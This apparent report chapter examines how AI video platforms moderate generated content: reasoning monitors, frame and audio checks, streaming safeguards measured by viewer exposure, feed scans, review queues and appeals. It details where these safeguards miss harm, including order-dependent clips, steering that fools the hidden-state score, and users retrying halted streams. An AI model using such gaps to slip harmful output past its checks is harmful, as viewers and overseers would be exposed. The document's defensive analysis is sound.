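*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL on a reversed video with position information that suggested the original order. The model still chose the reversed event at 2.4 times the rate expected by chance. Another model relied on the position information instead of the pictures. Qwen3-VL therefore seems able to use the order of events on some tasks, even though the order did not help it recognise emotions.

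A platform could test whether its output check uses the order of frames by running it on clips whose meaning changes when they play backwards. If reversing the clips never changes the verdict, the check probably isn't using the order for the rule being tested. Reading frames together can help. When Cao and colleagues tested checks on live-generated video, an image detector let more harmful frames reach viewers than a model that read each segment as a clip.

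### What a transcript leaves out

On Sora, OpenAI scanned speech transcripts and blocked attempts to generate music that imitated living artists or existing works. It acknowledged in March 2026 that "perfect protections are difficult" for audio.

A transcript keeps the words but loses most other information. "You'll be fine" can be reassuring or threatening, depending on the voice. A scream or a gunshot may not appear in the transcript at all, and *AudioGuard* (2026) confirms that transcripts give a check little or no information about harmful sounds without speech. The same research found that AI judges could often identify a risky subject from the words but miss that the speaker sounded like a child or a celebrity. That could be a serious gap for an app that generates realistic voices.

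*From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026) compared transcripts with the original audio on data from a video and live-streaming platform in more than 100 regions. Using the audio improved a combined measure of precision and recall, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.041 for rules where tone and other non-verbal sounds often matter, but by only 0.003 for another set of rules. Further training increased both gains.

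A system can also add descriptions of the audio to the transcript. *Beyond the Explicit* (2026) uses an audio model to describe the speaker's emotional tone and any notable background sounds, then gives these descriptions to the model that judges the video. This helps with words that look harmless in writing but sound menacing. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) instead trains one model to check text, images, video and audio without turning everything into text first.

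### Models that apply written rules

OpenAI added a reasoning monitor to Sora 2 to catch harmful videos that the prompt filter had missed. The monitor is a model trained to apply content rules and reason about a case before deciding whether to block it. It ran alongside classifiers for child sexual abuse material.

A reasoning monitor can take a written rule as input along with the content, so the company can change what it blocks by editing the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which learns from thousands of examples labelled safe or unsafe, not from the written rules, so the company has to retrain it whenever a rule changes. With a reasoning monitor, a platform that wanted to allow fake blood in Halloween videos could add an exception to its rule without collecting thousands of new examples.

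OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for reaching the same decisions as human experts. The company often starts with strict rules when it launches a model and adjusts them after seeing how people use it. For a new video app, being able to adjust the rules may matter as much as accuracy, because the company can't know in advance which acceptable clips they will block.

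These monitors can use a lot of computing power. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning accounted for as much as 16% of the total, though the company didn't give a figure for Sora. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of its monitor. In areas such as self-harm, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to select content for the slower model to review.

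*SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar two-step system for video. A small classifier checks each clip in about 0.04 seconds. If its confidence is below 90%, the system passes the clip to a reasoning model, which takes about five seconds. The system averaged 1.76 seconds per clip and 76.7% accuracy across seven categories, the same accuracy as when the reasoning model reviewed every clip.

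The fast classifier alone had a lower average accuracy than the two-step system, at 73.1%, but it wrongly put only 12.4% of safe clips in a harmful category, compared with 20.5% for the two-step system. The average understates this difference because it gives the safe category the same weight as each of the six harmful ones, whereas most clips on a real platform would be safe. SafeLens also samples at most one frame a second, so in 30-frame-a-second video it would miss at least 80% of six-frame bursts.

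### OpenAI's test of Sora 2

OpenAI published results for the full Sora 2 safety system in six categories. Its testers collected thousands of prompts designed to produce rule-breaking videos. OpenAI ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of Sora 2, meant to follow requests without refusing, so that the safety system would have harmful videos to catch. OpenAI then graded the videos, turned them into an automated test, and ran its production checks on frames, captions and audio transcripts.

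| Category | Unsafe content blocked | Benign content allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% |
| Nudity and sexual content that uses a person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% |
| Other nudity and sexual content | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| Prohibited political persuasion | 95.52% | 98.67% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% |

The first column is recall. The system missed about one in 20 violent clips but only about one in 330 self-harm clips. It also blocked 5.4% of benign content in the self-harm category, more than in any other. We would expect this pattern if OpenAI had set a stricter threshold for self-harm.

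In the two rows on nudity, however, the system did better in both columns when the clip used a person's likeness, which a stricter threshold can't explain. The likeness may have made the decision easier, or OpenAI may have used easier examples. The system card gives no sample sizes and does not describe the examples in enough detail to tell.

The table has no row for child safety, deception or bullying. OpenAI acknowledged that some deceptive content depends heavily on context and is hard for classifiers to detect, and the published figures don't include those cases. OpenAI also didn't report separate results for clips that are harmful only because of the order of events, so it is unclear whether the reasoning monitor catches these clips, which a frame check misses.

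If the benign clips came from the same adversarial prompts, they were probably closer to breaking a rule than ordinary videos are, so the system would falsely block ordinary videos less often than it blocked these clips. Only tests on the live app could show how the system handles real requests.

Google published even less about its newer video model than OpenAI did about its own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026) mentions safety testing and "advanced production filters" but gives no figures for how much harmful video the filters catch or how much permitted video they block.

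### Rules that are harder to judge from a clip

Nahin and colleagues' test on AI-generated clips included some of the categories missing from OpenAI's table. It compared their system with other models, including GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The table shows how often each put a clip in exactly the right category.

| Correct category | GPT-5.4 | SafeLens |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 94.0% | 92.3% |
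| Violence | 84.1% | 65.7% |
| Illegal activity | 52.6% | 70.5% |
| Extreme content | 47.6% | 89.8% |
| Abuse | 28.3% | 62.3% |
| Misinformation | 16.4% | 76.4% |
| Safe | 90.8% | 79.5% |

These figures understate how many harmful clips a platform would stop. If a model labels an abusive clip as violent, the answer counts as wrong, but the platform could still block the clip. In the bottom row, every error is a safe clip that the model put in a harmful category. GPT-5.4 did this to 9.2% of safe clips and SafeLens to 20.5%.

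Some categories of harmful content are much easier to catch in the finished video than others. Sexual content is usually visible in the picture, but a false news report may look exactly like a real one, and a model can't identify it as misinformation without information about the events. SafeLens did much better on misinformation after training on labelled examples, but it may have learned what misinformation in this dataset tends to look like, and a new false story could look quite different.

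### One monitor for requests and results

OpenAI has continued to use reasoning monitors in its image generators. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, a language model first checks whether the request breaks a rule. If the request passes, a reasoning monitor examines the text and any uploaded images before generation. The same monitor then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

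With Sunburst, one of the two models in the release, 1.09% of test prompts got an unsafe picture past OpenAI's safeguards. The figure was 1.41% for Flare, the other model, and 1.64% for Images 2.0, the previous generator. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the test doesn't show that the new system lets fewer unsafe pictures through.

The results also varied by category. With Sunburst, unsafe pictures got through for 0.52% of sexual prompts and 2.86% of prompts about crime and other wrongdoing. The difference is larger if we exclude prompts that led to safe pictures. Of the rest, the system blocked more than 99% of the sexual prompts but only about 78% of those about wrongdoing. These shares may be slightly too high, because OpenAI's "blocked" group could include requests that would have produced a safe picture.

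For extremism, the failure rate was zero, but the published percentages are consistent with a test of only 39 prompts. Even if the true failure rate were 7%, a test that small would show no failures about 6% of the time.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports separate results for the prompt filter and the output check, which the report on Images 2.5 doesn't. In its test, 685 of 3,112 generated pictures broke a rule. The output check caught 598 of them (87.3%), and the prompt filter would have caught 529 (77.2%). Together they would have caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

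The output check therefore caught 129 pictures that the prompt filter missed. In OpenAI's nudity test of the first Sora, adding output checks had stopped only about one more request. But that test included all rule-breaking requests, even any that might have produced a harmless video. The image test included only pictures that broke a rule, so it gives a better idea of what each check contributes.

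The prompt filter caught 60 of the 87 rule-breaking pictures that the output check had missed (69%), which is not far below its overall success rate of 77.2%. Using both checks would have helped much less if they had tended to fail on the same cases.

Images 2.0 also had a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasoned about a request before making a picture and often turned a harmful request into a safe one. In this mode, 6.7% of pictures broke a rule, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. But the checks missed 12.5% of the rule-breaking pictures in thinking mode, compared with 3.9% in standard mode. As a result, slightly less than 1% of all pictures in each mode were unsafe and got past the checks.

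## What changes when viewers see the video as it is generated?

Newer video generators can stream, showing each piece of a video while they make the next. By the time the last frame is ready, the user has watched all the others. An output check on the finished clip can still keep it from spreading, but it can't protect that user.

### Generators that stream

Most video generators work on all the frames of a clip together, so no part is ready until the whole clip is. *Towards Instant Video Generation* (2026) describes how Runway, which develops video generators, adapts such a model for streaming. The company retrains the model to make frames in order, using only earlier frames, and then trains a faster version that needs just a few computing steps per frame. The user can start watching almost at once and give new instructions while the video is being generated.

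Some systems already generate video while the user watches. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a research preview that generates continuous video and sound in response to what the user does. Google opened a similar system, Genie 4, to some paying subscribers on 18 November 2026 (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026) and to developers the next day (Google, *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). Users can change the weather or add a character while the scene is running, and a session lasts about a minute. In *Genie 4*, Google DeepMind promises strict guardrails in line with those on its other models, but does not explain how it checks video that somebody is already watching.

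These tools are for individual users, not social feeds, so the person most likely to see harmful material is the one who wrote the request. If a platform streamed the video live to an audience, every viewer would see whatever the check missed.

Safety plans don't always account for streaming. *SANA-Streaming* presents a video editing system fast enough for live broadcasts, but the output check it suggests needs frames from the end of the video, which haven't been generated while the broadcast is still running.

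### Runway's check on a live stream

McDowell (2026), in *Moderation in Real Time*, describes the system that Runway built for its forthcoming real-time models. The system first checks the user's text and any uploads, which must be quick because the user expects the stream to start right away. While the user watches, the system sends frames to a classifier and stops the stream if the classifier finds prohibited content. A final check examines the whole video before the user can download or share it, because some violations show only in context.

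The live review takes less than half a second on average. In Runway's tests, the input check blocked the most problematic content, but borderline requests sometimes produced glimpses of prohibited material, such as nudity, before the stream stopped. McDowell expects users to see such material for less than a second, though half a second of video at 24 frames a second contains 12 frames.

That estimate applies only when the classifier recognises the violation. Runway gives no figures for how often the classifier misses a violation and lets the stream continue, or how often it halts acceptable streams. The delay also depends on how often the system sends the classifier a frame. At one frame a second, a violation could be on screen for almost a second before the classifier received it, and the review would add another half-second. Runway presumably sends frames more often. Runway doesn't mention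 sound in its description, though GWM Worlds 2 and Genie 4 both generate it live.

The classifier is CoPE-B, from the company Zentropi. Like the reasoning monitor in Sora 2, it applies written rules, but it saves time by answering yes or no without reasoning first. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B-MM* describes the version that can read images and video, but gives accuracy figures only for text. The model found 98% of the text samples that broke a rule on sexual content but only 56% of those that broke a rule on violence. Zentropi had no public benchmark for images, so it is hard to tell how well the model judges video frames.

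Zentropi also advises against using the model without human review when the stakes are high. No reviewer could respond within half a second, but a user whose video is halted by mistake usually loses only a clip. Mistaken halts would matter more if they counted towards a ban, because Runway automatically suspends users who repeatedly break its rules.

Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists no new real-time video model of its own between the announcement of this system in mid-September and 20 November 2026. The published results therefore come from the company's own testing rather than everyday use.

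### Counting what the viewer saw

For a finished clip, it is enough to know whether the check blocked it. For a stream, it also matters when. Cao and colleagues therefore measure exposure as the number of harmful frames a viewer sees before the safeguard acts. Their generator releases a stream in N short chunks. If the first harmful chunk is number v, and the safeguard withholds chunk s and everything after it, then:

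exposure = h(v) + h(v + 1) + … + h(s − 1)

Here h(t) is the number of harmful frames in chunk t. Exposure is zero if the safeguard stops the stream at or before chunk v. If it never stops the stream, s is N + 1 and the sum runs to the end.

Suppose a stream has seven chunks, and every chunk from the third onward contains 12 harmful frames. If a safeguard withholds every chunk from the fifth onward, viewers still see the third and fourth, so exposure is 24 frames. Without a safeguard, it would be 60.

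The researchers also count how many harmless streams a safeguard interrupts, because one that stopped every stream immediately would reduce exposure to zero but be useless. The exposure measure treats a mildly violent frame the same as a horrific one, and it counts frames for a single viewer, however large the audience.

### A cheap score that calls in an expensive model

The most accurate check in the study was a vision-language model that was given each chunk as a short clip. Running it on every chunk takes a lot of compute, so Cao and colleagues built a two-stage method that runs the model only on chunks selected using a lightweight score.

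While the generator makes a chunk, it computes a large set of numbers that represent the scene, called its hidden state. These numbers exist before the chunk becomes visible frames. A small model reads them and scores how likely the chunk is to be harmful, which takes 1.8 milliseconds, or about 0.1% of the time needed to generate the chunk. If the score is below a threshold, the viewer sees the chunk without further checks. Otherwise, the system holds the chunk for about a third of a second while the video model examines it. The stream stops only if both conditions are true:

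stop if score ≥ threshold and the video model judges the chunk harmful

If the low-compute score wrongly flags a chunk, the video model can clear it after a short delay and some extra computing. The company can therefore set the flagging threshold as low as its computing budget allows.

One way to set the threshold for sending a stream to the video model is to run n harmless streams and sort the highest score from each in ascending order. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the share of harmless streams that the company is willing to send to the model. With 99 streams and α at 5%, that is the 95th score. This limits how often similar harmless streams go to the video model, but it does not limit viewers' exposure to harmful video.

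### Results on 599 streams

The main test used the same 374 unsafe and 225 ordinary prompts as the researchers' prompt-filter test. Each prompt produced an 81-frame stream lasting about five seconds, and the same automatic judge counted the harmful frames.

| Safeguard | Harmful frames seen per unsafe stream | Frames checked per harmless stream | Harmless streams stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.25 | 0 | 0% |
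| Video model on randomly chosen chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | 0.9% |
| Image classifier, 2 frames a second | 12.10 | 11.0 | 0.9% |
| Image classifier, 16 frames a second | 9.36 | 80.3 | 1.3% |
| Cheap score alone | 6.61 | 0 | 4.4% |
| Two-stage method | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.4% |
| Video model on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.8% |

The two-stage method let through 1.44 more harmful frames per unsafe stream than running the video model on every chunk, but it checked about a fifteenth as many frames from harmless streams. The video model did far worse when it examined a similar number of frames from random chunks, so most of the benefit came from using the low-compute score to choose chunks. When allowed about 40 frames per harmless stream, the two-stage method also reached 0.91.

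The two-stage method saved less on unsafe streams, where it checked 21.7 frames, compared with 32.6 when the video model ran on every chunk. Most requests on a real platform are harmless, so the overall saving there would probably be closer to the one on harmless streams.

An average of 2.35 harmful frames got through per unsafe stream, but few viewers would see exactly that many. In 81% of the unsafe streams, no harmful frame got through. In the rest, the average was about 12 frames, or three-quarters of a second.

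The image classifier in the table checked frames after the viewer had seen them, as Runway's does. When the researchers held each chunk until the classifier had checked it, exposure at 16 frames a second fell from 9.36 to 7.27. Most of the exposure therefore came from harmful content that the classifier missed, and a faster classifier would not have prevented that exposure.

The video model needed 0.32 seconds per chunk, and nearly every chunk lasted 0.75 seconds. A platform with enough hardware could probably check every chunk and still keep up with the viewer, so the main reason to use two stages is to reduce computing costs.

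The results also depended on the type of harm. The two-stage method cut exposure from 68.77 frames to 0.32 when sexual content appeared from the start, but only from 15.69 to 3.89 when the harm came from the order of events.

### Less obvious requests and longer streams

A prompt filter would have stopped nearly all the unsafe prompts in the main test, so a check on the stream is more useful for requests that don't name any harm. On the researchers' 509 requests of this kind, exposure was 7.91 frames without a safeguard. The two-stage method reduced it to 3.26 frames and the image classifier to 2.08, but the classifier checked about twice as many frames of harmless streams.

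Cao and colleagues explain that when a generator adds harm nobody asked for, it is usually visible in a single frame. They had also trained the low-compute score on streams where the user had asked for harm. After they retrained it on about half of the new streams, exposure on the other half fell from 3.89 frames to about 2.7, still above the 2.03 frames when the video model checked every chunk. A platform would probably have to keep retraining the score as its users' requests changed.

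Longer streams leave more time for harmful frames to reach viewers. Tripling the number of chunks, which made each stream about 16 seconds long, raised exposure without a safeguard to 134.01 frames. The two-stage method reduced exposure to 8.78 frames while checking 6.7 frames of each harmless stream, and to 3.76 frames when it checked 19.7. Random checks of 6.7 frames reduced exposure only to 116.49 frames. A one-minute Genie 4 session is nearly four times as long as these streams.

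Users of an interactive generator can also change their request partway through. In 360 streams, the researchers replaced a harmless opening request with a new one, and 240 of the new requests were unsafe. The two-stage method reduced exposure from 10.93 frames to 6.63, while running the video model on every chunk reduced it to 1.48. The hidden state still contained much of the harmless opening, so the picture changed before the low-compute score did.

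A platform can lower this risk by running its prompt filter on every new instruction. In a system like Genie 4, users can also change what they see by moving through the scene, and a prompt filter wouldn't check those movements.

### Why halting works better than steering

Halting generation ends the whole stream, so a company might prefer to replace the harmful chunk and continue. This is difficult because the generator builds each chunk on the ones before it. In the main test, once a stream turned harmful, 91.6% of its chunks from that point on were harmful.

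Cao and colleagues tried withholding the harmful chunk and generating it again while pushing the hidden state away from the patterns they associated with harm. The low-compute score fell back below the threshold in 88.3% of these attempts, but exposure fell only from 46.25 frames to 40.74. The intervention had changed the numbers used to compute the score without removing the harm from the picture. Even when they checked the visible frames of each replacement before releasing it, exposure was 25.09 frames, far more than when they halted the stream.

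### When the user tries again

Stopping a stream doesn't stop the user from submitting the same request again, and the next stream may get further.

The researchers gave each of the 374 unsafe prompts up to four attempts and added up the harmful frames across attempts. Exposure rose from 2.53 harmful frames on one attempt to 8.28 with the two-stage method, and from 0.91 to 2.34 when the video model ran on every chunk. The two-stage method eventually let a stream run to the end for 34% of the prompts, compared with 31% for the video model on every chunk. Some of those streams were probably harmless, since about a fifth of the unsafe prompts had produced no harmful frames even without a safeguard.

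A platform can reduce this exposure by keeping a record of the streams it stops. It could refuse a request that has already led to a stopped stream, or limit how many stopped streams an account may have in a day. The study tested neither measure.

### How far the figures carry over

The automatic judge used several image detectors and the same video model that ran the more compute-intensive check. That could make checks based on the video model look better than they are, so Cao and colleagues had an unrelated model label the same streams. By its labels, exposure was 28.84 frames without a safeguard, 21.92 with random checks and 0.66 with the two-stage method. When they adjusted this model to flag harmless chunks as often as the original judge did, exposure was 61.29, 52.70 and 9.85 frames. The ranking stayed the same, but the two-stage method's exposure varied about fifteenfold depending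 on how harm was defined.

The methods ranked similarly when people, rather than the automatic judge, assessed the video. To check the judge's decisions, 50 people reviewed 790 chunks, each shown as six still frames. The judge had caught 82.8% of the chunks they considered harmful or arguable. The sample included every chunk of 70 streams, so the researchers could recalculate exposure from the human judgments. Exposure was 48.6 frames without a safeguard, 39.1 with random checks, 3.1 with the two-stage method and 1.2 with the video model on every chunk.

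All the generators in the study belong to one family of open models. The two-stage method worked about as well on two other generators in that family, leaving 2.17 and 2.40 harmful frames, but a large commercial model may represent scenes quite differently. The method also needs access to the generator's hidden state. A platform that runs its own model has that access, but one that uses another company's generator may be able to check only the frames it receives.

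## What do feed scans and human reviewers catch after posting?

The checks described so far each have only seconds to assess one request or one video. Once a user posts a clip, the company can take longer. It can check the clip again under different rules, compare it with the user's other posts, or ask a person to watch it. It also has options besides releasing or blocking the clip.

### Making, sharing and recommending

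A platform decides whether a user may make a clip, whether they may share it, and whether to recommend it to strangers. A video in which a user makes fun of their own nose is harmless as a draft or a message to a friend, but a feed that recommends such videos to thousands of teenagers can do harm. Critiques of people's appearance were among the content OpenAI might keep out of the Sora feed.

OpenAI applied the same list to the feed, user galleries and other places where people shared clips, so a clip unsuitable to recommend could also disappear from its maker's gallery.

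OpenAI said the feed also had stricter thresholds. A company might, for example, withhold any video that a violence classifier scores above 0.9 but recommend only those below 0.4. A stage fight that scores 0.6 could then stay on the user's profile without reaching the feed. A stricter threshold makes sense here because mistakes do less harm when the user still has the video and can show it to friends than when it is blocked at creation. But the user may never find out that a video was kept out of the feed, because OpenAI notified users of enforcement actions and gave them a chance to respond without saying whether this counted as one.

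OpenAI applied its rules for under-18s to the public feed for viewers of all ages. Adults saw a tamer feed than they might have wanted, but a teenager mistaken for an adult lost less protection. Teenage accounts also had a default limit on continuous scrolling. The app did not recommend teenagers' profiles to adults, and parents could switch off the personalised feed. Ekō's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 exposes teens to violent, racist, and harmful content* (2025) reported that these settings did not always work in tests with teenage accounts.

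### What a second scan adds

OpenAI's automated tools scanned everything in the feed. Those clips had already passed the output check, so running the same classifier again at the same threshold would have added almost nothing. A feed scan catches more only if it is stricter, applies different or newer rules, or uses information added after the user made the clip, such as a caption or comments.

Violations are rare by this stage, so most clips the scan flags will be permitted. Suppose 100 of a million posted clips break a rule, and the scan catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag about 5,090 clips, of which only 90 would break the rule.

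Deleting every flagged clip would therefore remove about 5,000 permitted ones. The company could instead keep flagged clips out of the recommendations until someone has watched them. Watching the flagged clips would take about 42 hours at 30 seconds each, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the full million.

### Searching for what nobody has reported

The ten clips that the scan missed would stay in the feed until a user reported them or the company found them through proactive monitoring. The simplest way to monitor the feed is to watch a random sample of clips. If a share p of all clips breaks a rule, the chance that n random clips include at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

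If 1 in 10,000 clips contains a violation, a reviewer would need to watch about 30,000 clips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At 30 seconds each, that is 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work for one person, who would find three violations on average. This assumes the reviewer recognises every violation. Someone who recognises 80% of them would need to watch about 37,400 clips for the same chance.

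Finding one case proves the problem exists but gives little idea of how common it is. To estimate the rate to within about 50% either way, reviewers would need to find around 15 cases, which takes roughly 150,000 clips and 1,300 hours. If reviewers watch 3,000 random clips and find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000.

Random sampling is a poor way to remove rare clips but a good way to measure how common they are, because it doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what to look for. A company that wants to measure exposure can sample random views instead of clips, which makes a video with a million views a million times as likely to come up as a video with one.

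Targeted searches find more violations per hour. When a dangerous stunt becomes popular, reviewers can search for clips of it before the company has retrained any classifier. They can also look for links between accounts, such as a shared device or the same unusual prompts, which may show that a banned user has returned. On a platform that generates its own video, they can search the prompts that the filter refused. An account with 30 refused requests and one that produced a clip is worth reviewing, even if the clip seems fine.

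OpenAI has used such searches elsewhere. It described human investigators who monitored particular services for particular kinds of harm in its 2024 report under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. For example, they looked for people using OpenAI's tools to run scams and acted against the accounts involved. In its safety statements for Sora, OpenAI doesn't say how many feed clips its staff checked or how many violations they found.

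### A profile full of innocent clips

In October 2025 Katie Notopoulos, a journalist at Business Insider, changed her Sora settings to let anyone use her cameo. In her account, quoted by Willison (2025), a stranger then made a video in which she appeared pregnant. When she opened that user's profile, she found many videos of women who appeared pregnant and recognised them as fetish content. The consumer group Public Citizen (2025) cited her article the next month in a letter about Sora 2.

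A video of a pregnant woman breaks no obvious rule, so an output check would have been unlikely to block any of these clips. Willison, a software developer, calls the problem intractable because there are so many fetishes that he finds it hard to imagine a classifier that could protect people from all of them.

That is convincing for a classifier that examines one clip at a time. A check on the whole profile wouldn't need a list of fetishes, however. It could flag accounts that make the same change to many different people and send them to a reviewer. The pattern alone wouldn't justify a penalty, because someone who turns all their friends into astronauts or a shop advertising maternity clothes would also produce it. But a person who opens the profile can often tell the difference quickly, as Notopoulos did.

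A profile check can't protect the first few women, because it needs several clips to find a pattern. A setting on the cameo itself can protect them. By March 2026, according to OpenAI, people could turn on stricter guardrails that limited major changes to their appearance and helped keep them out of embarrassing situations. These guardrails don't require anyone to recognise a fetish, but they help only people who know about the setting.

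### Which clips a reviewer sees first

Scans, searches and users can flag far more clips than reviewers have time to watch, so the company has to rank the queue. One simple way is to multiply three estimates:

priority = chance of a violation × severity × views expected before review

A clip with a 30% chance of being a threat against a real person, a severity of 100 and 1,000 expected views would score 30,000. A clip with a 90% chance of being engagement bait, a severity of 1 and 20,000 expected views would score 18,000 and wait longer for review. The company has to choose the severity numbers itself, and they strongly affect the order of review.

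Counting views can also push serious cases down the queue. A humiliating fake video of a schoolgirl may have only 12 viewers, all of them her classmates. A company can avoid this by moving some categories to the top regardless of views. OpenAI's focus on the highest-impact harms suggests that severity mattered a lot on Sora, but the company didn't publish a formula for ranking cases.

The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked the company to prioritise AI content that users report, according to Bell (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*. That could help on Instagram, where AI clips appear among ordinary ones, but it would not help rank reports within Vibes, because every video there is AI-generated.

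These queues can get very long on large platforms. TikTok (2025) removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in the first half of 2025, according to its EU report. Reviewing each one for 30 seconds would have taken 160 people working eight hours every day, not counting time spent on flagged items that broke no rule. If fewer than two in 100 flagged items broke a rule, as in the feed-scan example, reviewing them all would have taken about 9,000 people.

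### What reviewers notice and what they miss

A reviewer can open a profile, read the comments and see that a joke about a classmate is the tenth that week. Reviewers can also recognise a problem that no written rule covers.

Reviewers sometimes lack context. Two friends may have agreed on an insulting joke in a conversation off the platform, which reviewers can't see. Reviewers may also not know the slang, the language or the local politician in the clip. Their main advantage in working for the company that made the video is access to the prompt, which they lose if their screen doesn't show it.

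People also disagree about borderline clips. In Cao, Guo and colleagues' test of frame order, human viewers did not always agree with the AI judge. They were not trained reviewers, who would have detailed rules and could be more consistent. Training can't settle every case, though, because reviewers applying a rule against bullying must still decide what counts as bullying.

Watching violence and abuse for hours every day can also damage reviewers' mental health. A company can mute the clips, blur them or show still pictures, but each of these removes evidence. People in the frame-order test caught far more harm from eight stills than from one, so eight small stills may be a reasonable first view if reviewers can play the full clip when unsure.

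### Penalties and appeals

Platforms also act against accounts, because removing a clip doesn't stop its maker from generating another. On Sora, OpenAI removed content, applied penalties, and combined automation with human review to detect patterns of misuse.

It is hard to tell how often this happened. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers the first Sora model but not the Sora 2 app. According to the letter, warnings count as actions, and one piece of content can lead to several actions, such as hiding the content and closing the account. The number of actions therefore doesn't show how many clips were bad or how many users were banned.

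Automatic penalties can turn a small error rate per clip into a large chance of wrongly banning a user. If a platform wrongly flags 1% of permitted clips and bans an account after three flags, a user who posts 200 permitted clips has a 32% chance of being banned, assuming the mistakes are independent. The most active users face the greatest risk, even if they break no rules. The company could reduce this risk by letting old flags expire or by having a person confirm each flag before it counts towards a ban.

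Appeals can also correct mistakes. Under the Digital Services Act, users can complain to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about social media and had made more than 1,500 decisions by the end of August 2025. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) shows that more than three-quarters went against the platform, although users won some of these cases by default because the platform had sent no content to review.

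Users are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so this doesn't mean platforms are wrong three-quarters of the time. Maynard, a blogger, added up the figures in platforms' own filings for the second half of 2025 and found a lower rate. Platforms reversed about four in ten of the decisions that users appealed. That figure is rough because platforms count complaints in different ways, and it too covers only decisions that somebody challenged.

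Account suspensions are especially hard for outside bodies to review. In the vast majority of these cases, platforms were unable or unwilling to provide the content, according to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026). A company that generates its own clips could keep them with their prompts, which would give an appeal body better evidence than most uploads can.

### Reporting child abuse material

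US law requires technology companies to report suspected child sexual abuse material to NCMEC through its CyberTipline. NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them to law enforcement. The figures for 2026 come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, and those for the two earlier years come from TechStory.

| Period | OpenAI's reports | Pieces of content reported |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
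| January to June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January to June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports from OpenAI rose by 69% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. More abuse, more users or better detection could explain the rise. The totals cover the whole company, with no separate figure for Sora, which closed in April. OpenAI says it may send several reports about one user or one file, and it sends supplementary reports when it has more information about the worst cases, so the totals don't show how many offenders there were.

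OpenAI's share of the total is small. Reports from online companies in 2025 contained 61.8 million files, including 26.3 million videos, according to NCMEC.

Investigators have complained that many reports are useless to them. *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*, a Digital Watch article, describes officers who must check every report by hand, even when it is unlikely to lead to evidence. Investigators said that teenagers' conversations and incomplete data made up a sizeable portion of the alerts, and that genuine cases were becoming harder to find.

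The complaint also came up in a New Mexico trial in March 2026. State officials called many of Meta's tips "trash", according to *Meta defends CSAM reporting practices in New Mexico trial* (Hughes and Dinzeo, 2026). Meta's head of child safety policy blamed the federal reporting law. That defence is plausible, because a company that must report what it suspects has good reason to send doubtful cases too. But those cases leave investigators with less time for children in danger.

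OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* calls for standards that would make reports more useful, for human review, and for a consistent way to classify suspected synthetic material. A platform that generates its own video can help with classification by telling investigators that its model made a file and whether the user started from an uploaded photograph. A generated video may still show a real child, but this information helps investigators decide where to look first.

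### Meta's move from reviewers to AI

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. It wants AI to take over work such as repetitive reviews of graphic content. People will continue to write the rules, evaluate the systems and make the most complex decisions, including final decisions on appeals from users whose accounts were disabled.

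Meta published several early results. In tests on adult sexual solicitation, the AI caught more than twice as much violating content as the review teams, and its error rate was more than 60% lower. This result is the most persuasive because just making a check stricter would normally catch more violations but also produce more mistakes. Meta didn't give the sample size or the original error rate.

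One Meta system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but Meta didn't estimate how many the system missed. User reports about the most impersonated celebrities fell by more than 80%, which could mean fewer impersonators or fewer people reporting them. In a broader test, views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. This drop is smaller, but it measures what people saw.

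None of these results concerns AI-generated video, and Meta's announcement doesn't mention Vibes. Some of the methods could still be useful for AI-generated video. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company's AI considers profile details and posting patterns to detect impersonation. That kind of evidence would have exposed the profile in the cameo case, where each clip looked harmless.

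The change may be happening faster than the March announcement suggested. In June, the Financial Times reported that Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026). AI was already doing half of the company's content review, according to an Axios report cited in Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). Despite Hutchinson's headline, a 90% cut in workload for some formats need not mean a 90% cut in staff, since the cases left for people are likely to take longer.

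The News International warned that the faster rollout could make outcomes less predictable. The Oversight Board is also studying how companies can use language models for moderation while protecting free expression and reducing harm, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). Its sharpest criticism is of Meta's rules on AI deepfakes, which it called "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" in September, according to Bell. Meta says the move to AI won't change its rules, and better enforcement can't stop harmful content that the rules allow.

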